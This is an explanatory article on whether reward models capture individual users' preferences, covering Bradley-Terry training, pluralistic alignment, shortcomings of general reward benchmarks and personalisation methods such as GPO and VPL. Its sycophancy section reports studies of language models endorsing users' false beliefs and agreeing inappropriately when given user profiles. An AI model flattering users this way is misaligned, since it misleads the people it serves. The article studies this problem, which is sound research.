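# Testing Whether Reward Models Capture Individual Users' Preferences

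## Reward models and the case for modelling individual preferences

A reward model scores a language model's responses to prompts, as a substitute for human judgement. People cannot rate every answer that a chatbot such as ChatGPT might give, so developers ask a limited number of people to compare some answers and train the reward model on those choices. They then use its scores to train the chatbot or to choose which of several drafts a user sees.

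Most reward models receive only the prompt and the response. Such a *user-blind* reward model ranks answers in the same order for everybody. A *personal* reward model also receives information about the user, such as past questions, past choices or a written description, so its ranking can change from one person to the next. The case for building personal reward models, and for testing whether they work, starts from the observation that people who read the same two answers often disagree about which is better. Some of that disagreement comes from taste, need or conviction, and would remain even after further fact-checking.

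### How a reward model learns, and what developers do with it

Training starts with comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and picks one, which becomes the *chosen* response; the other becomes the *rejected* response. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual way of turning such choices into scores. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit that number to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

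$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the first response scores 3 and the second scores 2, the formula gives $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 73%. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training lowers the average of $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over all pairs. With a one-point gap, this loss is 0.31 when the person chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they chose the other, so the choices that the model failed to predict affect its scores most.

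By the same arithmetic, if 73 people in 100 pick the first answer and 27 pick the second, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about one point. The minority's choices only make the gap smaller, and the first answer still scores higher.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning they adjust the language model, which in this role goes by the name *policy*, so that it earns more reward without drifting too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal end point of that process as

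$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores one point above another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before; with $\beta = 2$, 7.4 times. In *Best-of-N* selection nobody retrains anything. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the top scorer. This too is a strong push. If one response in ten belongs to the tenth of answers that the reward model scores highest, then with N = 16 the user receives one of these 81% of the time.

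Tests use the same format as the training data. Evaluators take pairs whose chosen response they know, have the reward model score both responses, and count the pair as correct when the chosen one scores higher. A model that gets 150 of 200 pairs right has a *pairwise accuracy* of 75%; guessing gives 50%. A score lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Some reward models are *LLM judges*, language models prompted to read both responses and name the better one. Because these judges can favour a position, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the order of each pair when testing them.

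This measure depends on who decided which response was the chosen one. That hardly matters when the flaw is a bug in a program or a wrong date, but it matters a good deal for advice. Lambert and colleagues note that several older preference test sets have an accuracy ceiling of 60 to 70% because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another.

### Three meanings of pluralism

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits an "average" human preference and so treats informative variation between people as noise. They want *pluralistic* systems, which can represent many values and perspectives, and they distinguish three meanings of the term. The prompt "Should my father, who can no longer cope alone, move into a care home?" can illustrate all three.

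An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is the range of opinion that a public finds acceptable.) It would list the care home, paid help in the father's own house, a move to a child's home, and following his own wishes. It would leave out abandoning him to manage alone. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes a way to train a single small model to answer like this.

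A *steerable* model receives the prompt together with an attribute, such as a value or a school of thought, and returns a response that follows from that attribute. A model steered towards "children owe their parents care at home" would help the user plan for their father to move in with them, while one steered towards "a carer's own health comes first" would help them choose a good care home. The difficulty is deciding which attributes to allow.

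A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a given population would. Suppose that half the adults in a country would favour family care, 30% paid help and 20% a care home. If asked the question a hundred times, the model would recommend these options in about those proportions. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but poorly suited to the worried son or daughter, because the advice they received would depend on chance.

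Of the three kinds, only the steerable one can serve a particular person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes personalisation as steerable, with one user's values as the target and personal reward models among the methods. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the three kinds and also considers whose judgements define success, which may be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For personalisation, they are the judgements of one person.

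At that level, a user-blind reward model fails when users disagree about the same responses. Two users might send the same prompt about their fathers and read the same two responses, one in favour of home care and one in favour of a care home. If the first user prefers the home-care response and the second prefers the other, this is a *preference reversal*. A score $r(x,y)$ that depends only on prompt and response must rank the two responses in the same order for both users, so it will be wrong about one of them however much data its developers collect. A score $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is information about the user, can be right about both.

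Sorensen and colleagues propose something close to this with "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks. Each juror has their own scoring function, for which developers could train a separate reward model, and a welfare function combines the jurors' scores into one. A personal reward model also represents one person's preferences, but its scores aren't combined with anyone else's.

### What belongs to the person

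Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, argue for learning users' preferences rather than relying on users to state them. They say that most people are poor at writing instructions for language models and may not know their own preferences well enough to put them into words, whereas picking one of two answers takes little effort. They therefore define the task as estimating each user's unobservable reward function from a set of that user's choices, often only 5 to 15 pairs. They test the estimate by its pairwise accuracy on other pairs that the same user judged.

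So few choices can be explained by several different preferences. Ryan and colleagues separate preferences about *content* (what the response conveys: knowledge, opinions, values, recommendations) from preferences about *presentation* (how it conveys it: style, personality, formatting, length). If the first user above picks a short response in favour of home care over a long one in favour of a care home, the choice alone does not show whether the user was choosing brevity or home care. A reward model that wrongly attributes the choice to brevity will keep favouring short answers for someone who wanted their sense of duty taken seriously.

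People's earlier choices seem to predict their preferences at least as well as the groups they belong to. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes oversimplify the people they describe, and results from Ryan and colleagues suggest that using such attributes also improves predictions little. Ryan and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people around the world rated the responses of several language models, often on values and controversial topics. An LLM judge built on the smallest of three Llama models predicted users' choices with 51.7% accuracy, and with 55.0% when given their demographic details. The details raised the middle model's accuracy from 52.8% to 54.1% but made no real difference for the largest (54.4% without, 53.9% with). The largest model did better, at 57.8%, when it saw a selection of the user's own earlier choices. All these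 figures are close to chance, partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which other judges strongly disagreed, so they should be interpreted cautiously.

### The worry about flattery

A reward fitted to what a user likes might teach the policy to tell that user what they like to hear. This problem, called *sycophancy*, is the most serious objection to personalised rewards because its mechanism is well understood and already operates without personalisation.

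Shapira and colleagues show that, when a user signals a false belief, optimisation makes endorsement of that belief more common if endorsing responses earn more reward than correcting ones. For example, if the original model endorses the belief 30% of the time and every endorsement scores one point above every correction, the formula for the end point of training gives an endorsement rate of 54% at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. To find out how often real reward models favour endorsement, they wrote 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each of many factual questions with a mistaken user, and scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made endorsement more frequent as N grew, while on the others it made endorsement less frequent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports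 a similar bias in five reward models. Among the questions where a model ranked the right answer first when no user made a suggestion, each model agreed with users' wrong suggestions in over 24% of cases.

Personal reward models might make this worse, because they learn from people's judgements of responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest in this setting, since a judge who shares a misconception in the prompt will reward agreement with it. They did not test the conjecture, and the evidence from existing data is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the two responses in human-labelled pairs and computed how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 points in a dataset labelled by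 crowdworkers, 8.6 points in votes by real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators from five countries. These margins are small and were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among Arena users, who judge answers to their own questions, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm or refute the conjecture.

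In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and soon withdrew it because it was too flattering. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory, and that each change may have contributed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The clicks were pooled over all users, so the case is stronger evidence against using raw approval as a reward than against modelling individuals.

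More direct evidence comes from chatbots that receive a user profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each from an invented persona and inviting agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied real users, 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on conflicts in which an online community had found the advice-seeker at fault. With the profile, the share of responses suggesting the advice-seeker was not at fault rose by 45 percentage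 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a user profile does not inevitably make a model more sycophantic.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "That exception, and the near-zero effect for Claude 4.6 Opus, suggest that the link is not inevitable.")*

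Neither experiment gave the profile to a reward model, but a third comes closer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an LLM judge to reward a small policy according to written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some criteria rewarded agreement outright, and policies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than policies trained to suppress it. The researchers chose the values for their likely bias, so we can't infer much about ordinary training from the figure. The experiment does show how a criterion meant to encourage supportiveness can reward a model for not correcting people. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse support with endorsement.

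Defenders of personal rewards can reply in part that agreeing with the user is often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or resistance, and a user who asks for shorter answers is the authority on that preference. For cases where agreement is wrong, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point cancels the lead and brings the rate back to 30%. This remedy needs a reliable detector of such endorsements, and Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction.

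These replies don't resolve the difficulty that a user may really prefer the flattering answer. A reward model that predicts this preference is correct, and its pairwise accuracy goes up. High accuracy is evidence that the model captures the user's preferences, but the developer still has to decide whether to act on them.

### Narrowing, intrusion and fixed standards

Personalisation may also narrow what people hear. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that personalised language models increase selective exposure and might trap users in filter bubbles. Jain and colleagues found something similar when students rated explanations of political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer those views accurately.

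However, a model that ignores who the user is also narrows the range of views people see. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. Alignment training raised this distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for one Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The models are old and they call the evidence initial, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same few answers is a poor way to counter filter bubbles. It may be better to combine the kinds of pluralism. The user with the ailing father could then see all the reasonable options, with those that fit the user's priorities worked out in most detail.

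The method of Ryan and colleagues partly answers the privacy objection, because it needs a handful of choices and no identity data. But a model can still infer personal details that users were never asked for from their ordinary conversations. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini used two weeks of conversations to produce a somewhat accurate description of the political views of 71% of the students.

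Finally, some standards should not vary with the user. Sorensen and colleagues want customisation only within bounds, but admit that the choice of bounds could be criticised as arbitrary. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, distinguishes deference on facts, on memories the user never shared, and on values. The first two are easy to rule out, because a user's profile does not change what is true. Deference on values is harder to limit, because respecting users' values is much of the point of personalisation.

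Personalising only the tone of a model's answers can still affect their accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who lets users choose the tone therefore still has to check separately that the answers are accurate.

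## Why tests of general quality miss personal preference

A user's liking for a response has a part that other users share and a part that is the user's own. If $r(u,x,y)$ is the reward that response $y$ to prompt $x$ has for user $u$, we can write it as

$$r(u,x,y) = g(x,y) + d(u,x,y)$$

Here $g$ is the average reward over all users and stands for general quality. The term $d$ is this user's reward minus that average, and stands for personal preference. For any one response, $d$ averages to zero over all users. Neither term can be observed directly, because people supply choices rather than scores.

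A user prefers response A to response B when A's lead in general quality $g$ plus its lead in personal preference $d$ is above zero. For the two users with an ailing father, suppose that the home-care response leads by 1 in general quality. In personal preference, it leads by 2 for the first user and trails by 3 for the second. The totals are 3 and −2, so the two users choose differently. Now suppose that the care-home response also contains a dangerous mistake about the father's medicine, which raises the home-care response's lead in general quality to 10. The totals become 12 and 7, so both users choose home care, and their choices no longer reveal that their preferences differ. Tests of general quality consist largely of pairs like this.

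### The ceiling for a user-blind reward model

Suppose a share $p$ of users prefers A and the rest prefer B. A reward model that has no information about the user is right for a share $p$ of users if it scores A higher and $1-p$ if it scores B higher, so it can be right for at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ of them.

Imagine that a large group of users judges three pairs of responses, and that 90%, 60% and 50% of them, respectively, prefer response A. A user-blind model can average at most 66.7% accuracy, which requires picking the majority's choice whenever there is one. A personal reward model could reach 100% if its information about each user is enough to determine their choice. An accuracy of 66.7% would therefore be the best possible result for the user-blind model but a mediocre one for the personal model.

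The ceiling is higher when the prompt reveals something about the user. Suppose half of all users write terse prompts, and 90% of them prefer short answers. The other half write long, chatty prompts, and only 30% of them prefer short answers. A model that always favours the short answer is right for 60% of users. A model that favours short answers to terse prompts and long answers to chatty ones is right for 80%, without seeing any profile. When users judge answers to their own prompts, $p$ therefore has to be the share among people who would send that prompt, which may differ greatly from the share among all users.

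The data are often insufficient to calculate the ceiling. If only one person judged each pair, then 100% of the pair's judges preferred the chosen response, whatever the true value of $p$. With a few judges per pair, a ceiling computed from the share of judges in the larger camp is still too high. When users are evenly split on a pair, the larger camp contains on average 75% of the judges if there are two and 69% if there are five. Two judges per pair are enough to bound the ceiling, however. If two users drawn at random agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}+\sqrt{(a-\tfrac{1}{2})/2}$. For example, if they agree on 75% of pairs, the ceiling is between 75% and 85%.

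### What standard training learns when users differ

A trained reward model may not match the majority's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the person choosing but is not given to the reward model. Examples include the person's identity, the instructions labellers worked from, and carelessness.

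Their main theorem concerns Bradley-Terry training under ideal conditions: unlimited data, every pair of responses compared equally often, and a model free to give any response any score. Under those conditions the model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from the theory of voting:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers $a$ to $b$. In words, it is a response's average share of the vote against the alternatives.

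The response with the highest average win rate can differ from the one the majority wants. Suppose the question about the father has three responses, and 60% of users rank them care home, paid help, moving in with a child, from best to worst. The other 40% rank them paid help, moving in, care home. The care home wins 60% of the vote against each rival, so its average is 60%. Paid help wins 40% against the care home and 100% against moving in, for an average of 70%. Moving in averages 20%. The reward model will score paid help highest, although 60% of users prefer the care home. On that pair the model is right for 40% of users, when the maximum possible is 60%. If nobody had written the response about moving in, a model trained on the same users' preferences would have scored the care home highest.

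Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college, where most users come from high-income families. Most users therefore prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. As an illustration, suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 0 and the other content at 1, while the remaining 20% value them at 10 and 1. The grant information is worth 2 on average and the other content 1, so the grant information has the higher $g$. But 80% of users prefer the other content, so the reward model learns to score the grant information lower.

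Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking agrees with $g$ if the departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and all follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. These conditions fit careless clicking better than they fit taste, since people are likely to differ more over whether a parent belongs in a care home than over whether an answer is legible. They also prove that no method can recover the average ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. So a user-blind reward model leaves out individual preferences, and where users differ, their differences can also distort its estimate of general quality.

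Siththaranjan and colleagues also detect hidden context by training the model to output a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores in models trained on either half alone, but only 53% in a model trained on both halves without information about which half each label came from. The lower figure reflected the missing context, but in this experiment that context was the labelling instruction, not personal taste. A wide range of scores also shows only that people disagree about a response, not who would like it.

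### How general benchmarks make the rejected response

A reward model benchmark can test for personal preference only if users could disagree about its pairs, and disagreement falls quickly as the gap in general quality grows. Suppose that A's lead in $d$ varies across users along a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. When A and B are equal in general quality, half of the users prefer each. When A leads in $g$ by one standard deviation, 84% prefer A; at two it is 98%, and at three 99.9%. The user-blind ceiling takes the same values, so knowing the user can add at most 50 percentage points when A and B are equal, and at most 16, 2 and 0.1 points at leads of one, two and three standard deviations.

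Benchmark builders have several ways of making the chosen response clearly better. The crudest is to pair responses from models of very different ability. Lambert and colleagues did this for much of the Chat section of RewardBench, their collection of 2,985 test pairs. That section pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1. Most of the benchmark instead pairs correct code with buggy code, right solutions in mathematics with wrong ones, and refusals with responses that give dangerous instructions. Lambert and colleagues write that when one answer is better for factual or clear qualitative reasons, a good reward model will choose it 100% of the time. In the terms used above, they want pairs throughout the benchmark on which $p$ is as close to 1 as possible.

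Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can pass the strong-against-weak test by recognising the style of powerful models. In their benchmark, also called RM-Bench, both responses therefore usually come from the same model, GPT-4o, and the wrong one may differ only slightly. In one example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat are identical except that the correct one says the cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. For the chat questions, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert errors into correct answers, and had people check that the errors were there. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. These pairs are hard because the difference is easy to overlook, but the error makes a large difference in $g$, and readers who notice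 it have no reason to disagree about which response is better.

*RM-Bench* is also the clearest case of a general test that counts a possible personal preference as a defect. Liu and colleagues produced each response in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They then checked whether reward models still picked the correct answer when the wrong one was longer or more heavily formatted. One leading model did so only 46.6% of the time. This is a real fault, since hardly anyone wants a longer but false answer. But users also legitimately differ on length and formatting, and the benchmark never compares the three versions of the *correct* answer with one another. Those pairs would be nearly equal in general quality, so with labels from known users they could have served as a small test of personal preference.

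In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took a third approach, using GPT-4 as the judge. They collected answers from 14 language models to real users' prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then scored every answer on a five-point scale. Any two answers with different scores could form a pair if the gap was below 2.5 points. This limit leaves more room for disagreement than the other methods do. Human annotators who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness judgements and 78.0% of the harmlessness judgements, so in roughly a quarter of cases a person preferred the response that the benchmark counts as rejected. Some of these cases will be mistakes by GPT-4 or by the annotator, and some may be differences of taste. The benchmark stores only one label per pair, so nobody can tell which are which, and a reward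 model that correctly predicted a dissenting user's choice would be marked wrong.

Zhou and colleagues cover 49 kinds of request because preferences vary by task. For instance, people want concision in a summary but not necessarily in a story. However, their design varies only the task, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same five features.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to exclude subjective preference. They point out that benchmarks labelled by human or model preferences make someone's tastes the target, so they choose tasks with a checkable answer. Each prompt normally has one chosen and three rejected responses, so random guessing scores 25%. The rejected responses contain factual errors, break an explicit instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", reach the wrong result in mathematics, comply with harmful requests, or answer a slightly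 different question. On factual questions, they keep a response only if two language models, judging separately, agree on whether it is accurate. On safety, they are deliberately cautious wherever users might disagree about what a model should do. These decisions are sensible for a test of general skills, but together they remove the pairs on which $d$ could have decided the outcome.

One part of RewardBench 2, the Ties subset, does contain responses of equal quality. It has 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and by keeping the scores of the right answers closer together than the gap between right and wrong. The subset is meant to discourage strong or arbitrary preferences among correct answers, which is a reasonable aim for a user-blind model. But a personal reward model is supposed to score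 some correct answers well above others once it knows who is reading them, so a test of personal preference would have to check how the model ranks correct answers for a particular user.

The benchmarks rank models in much the same way, as one would expect given how similar their recipes are in effect. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models of their own training through several benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on RewardBench and 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench, though the models differed a good deal in strength, which tends to raise such figures. RewardBench 2 scores also had a correlation of 0.89 with a test made from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, which is more surprising. That test comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which criticises RewardBench for lacking diverse human preferences. But collecting votes from diverse people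 is not enough to test personal preference, because a user-blind model has no input identifying the voter and can at best predict what people who write such prompts tend to choose.

### What a high score would mean

Progress on these benchmarks has been uneven. In the tables published with them, the best reward model scored 89.0% on RewardBench, 70.1% on RM-Bench, 73.8% on RMB (an average that includes picking the best of several responses) and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. The first three figures date from 2024, and the RewardBench 2 table has Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among its newer entries, so these scores are lower limits for what models can do in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses both RewardBench and RewardBench 2 to compare LLM judges, though it drops the Ties subset, which does not fit its set-up.

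Even a score of 100% on all four would not show whether a reward model captures individual users' preferences. A model can earn full marks by ranking responses correctly by $g$ on pairs where $g$ decides, with $d$ set to zero for everyone. The original RewardBench results suggest that scores fall when people's own choices supply the labels. The top model scored 96.9% on the Chat section and 97.3% on reasoning, but 74.3% on a separate section of older preference datasets, where none of the 20 best models exceeded 75.3%. Lambert and colleagues gave this section half the weight of the others, partly because its labels are noisy. Some of that noise is surely error, but the rest may be what a test of personal preference should measure. Researchers can't separate the two using a dataset that does not record who made each choice.

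Personalized RewardBench allows a more direct comparison, because Ma and colleagues built its response pairs to differ mainly in personal fit. On RewardBench 2, the leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1% and a smaller model from the same family scores 74.7%, a lead of 9.4 points. On Personalized RewardBench, when neither model has information about the user, that lead averages 1.7 points across the three subject areas. Models there choose between two responses rather than four, which leaves less room for a lead, but the drop is still large.

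### Several dimensions and no user

Testing several qualities separately might improve on a single verdict. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pairwise test shows which response a model scores higher but not why. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It uses individual responses rather than pairs, and each response has a label for each dimension, such as "succinct" or "verbose". Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model, take the internal vector from which it computes its score, and train a small classifier to predict the label from that vector. If the classifier succeeds on new responses, the vector contains information about that dimension.

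The results show that much of this information is present before reward training. On the easier version, with two labels per dimension, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 79.6%, while the ordinary chat model of the same size averages 75.2%. Some of the scores may overstate what the models capture, since five of the reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if the classifier always chose the more common label.

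The larger difficulty is that knowing how verbose a response is does not tell anyone who wants verbosity. Suppose that a user's reward is a weighted sum of such dimensions,

$$r(u,x,y) = \sum_k w_k(u)\, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k$ is how much of dimension $k$ the response has and $w_k(u)$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. MRMBench tests whether a model represents the $f_k$. Personal preference is in the weights. A user with a weight of +1 on verbosity and a user with −1 agree perfectly about which of two responses is longer, and then choose opposite ones. A reward model with an excellent result on all six dimensions may still apply one fixed set of weights to everybody. And some preferences, like a feeling that children owe their parents care at home, are not among the six dimensions at all.

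The benchmark is still useful for personalisation, because a personal reward model needs the $f_k$. For example, a model that cannot tell a long answer from a short one cannot learn that a particular user likes short ones. But to test for the weights, the evaluator also needs information about the user.

### What a valid test needs

The arguments above imply five requirements. A test that meets only some of them can still be informative if its results are reported with appropriate caution.

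1. The two responses should match in general quality. People who know nothing about the user should find them about equally correct, relevant and helpful. Otherwise a model can pass on $g$ alone, as it can on the four benchmarks described above.

2. There should be a user-blind baseline: the same reward model, on the same pairs, without the information about the user. Matching is never exact and prompts give hints, so the baseline is often well above 50%. On the pairs of Ma and colleagues the best user-blind result is 75.9%. A personal reward model that scored 77% there would have gained about one point from knowing the user, not 27. It is also worth running the model with some *other* user's information. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain has nothing to do with the individual.

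3. The information about the user has to identify the preference. If a user's past choices all concern recipes, no model can be expected to infer from them what that user thinks about care homes, and a failure would reveal nothing about the model. One check is to give a strong model the user's criteria in writing. Ma and colleagues did so, and accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This confirms that the labels follow from the criteria. It does not confirm that anyone could work out the criteria from the user's history, which is a separate question and usually the harder one.

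4. Where possible, the test should include preference reversals. On these a user-blind model's accuracy is always 50%, so everything above that comes from information about the user. Reversals even make up for poor matching, because a lead in general quality helps on one judgement and hurts equally on the other. They are hard to collect from ordinary conversations, in which two people seldom send the same prompt and read the same answers.

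5. Evaluators should estimate the best attainable score. People are not perfectly consistent, and no model can predict a careless click. The simplest way to find out how much this matters is to show users some pairs twice. Suppose that they repeat their own choice 80% of the time, and that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. Then each choice has about an 11% chance of departing from the user's settled preference, and a model that knew everyone's settled preferences would score 89%. With a user-blind ceiling of 66.7%, as in the three-pair example, an accuracy of 75% would mean that the model had covered a little over a third of the distance that knowledge of the user could possibly cover.

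## How a reward model is told about the user

A personal reward model needs information about the user in a form it can process. Nearly all the methods that researchers compare start from a handful of the user's past choices between two responses. Five of the best-known methods turn those choices into numbers, and three turn them into text. Which tests can show whether a method works depends on the information it needs.

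### Predicting from a few scored examples

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the oldest of the eight. It uses an ordinary language model to convert each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts how much a given group likes each response. A group can be a country, a demographic category or one person.

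The network learns by filling gaps. At each training step, Zhao and colleagues pick a group, reveal its scores for a random number $m$ of its $n$ examples, and have the network predict the others. If $e_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $s_i$ its score, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid e_{1:n}, s_{1:m})\right]$$

This is the log-probability that the network assigns to the hidden scores, averaged over groups and values of $m$. Because the group keeps changing, memorising one group's tastes doesn't help, and the network has to learn to predict the rest of the scores from a few scored examples. Developers can therefore handle a new user without retraining, by inputting that user's scored examples together with the new responses.

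Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on opinion surveys, where the responses are the options of a multiple-choice question and the score is the share of the group that picked each option. If 60% of a country picks one option and 10% another, the scores show how large the gap is, whereas one person's choice between two chat responses shows only which one they prefer. GPO can also learn from pairwise choices, but they give it less information.

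### A hidden vector for each user

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, uses an encoder network that takes a set $D_u$ of pairwise choices made by user $u$. The encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ over vectors $z$, which represent whatever about the user explains those choices. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in $z$ mean. The reward model receives $z$ along with the prompt and response, so the Bradley-Terry formula uses scores of the form $r(x,y,z)$.

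Developers train the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\left[\log P(\text{the user's choice} \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The left-hand term goes up when $z$ helps to predict the user's choices. The right-hand term penalizes moving $z$ away from $p(z)$, a standard distribution that is the same for everyone, which discourages the encoder from overfitting to a few clicks. The training data differs from that of ordinary reward training only in that it must include several pairs from the same person. For a new user, the encoder computes $z$ from a few labelled pairs. The spread of the encoder's distribution over $z$ indicates how uncertain the estimate is, and Poddar and colleagues use it to choose the most informative pair to show next.

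However, the penalty is zero if the encoder outputs $p(z)$ for every user, so training can do best by ignoring $z$ when it improves the predictions only slightly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that this happens to VPL when users have supplied few choices and the reward model is very flexible. The reward model still accepts information about the user but ranks responses the same way for everybody. To fix this, they pair a real annotator with an invented "swap" annotator who makes the opposite choices, and train the encoder to treat the two as mirror images. Running the model with another user's information, as recommended above, detects this failure because the scores stay the same.

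### Weights on shared preferences

The other numerical methods assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few ingredients. The developer learns the ingredients from many users, then estimates only the mixture for each person.

In Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), *PAL*, the ingredients are typical preferences. The method borrows the *ideal point* model from psychology, which treats responses as points on a map and assumes that a person prefers whichever response lies closer to their own ideal. PAL places user $u$'s ideal point at a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes $p_k$:

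$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(u)\, p_k, \qquad w_k(u) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(u) = 1$$

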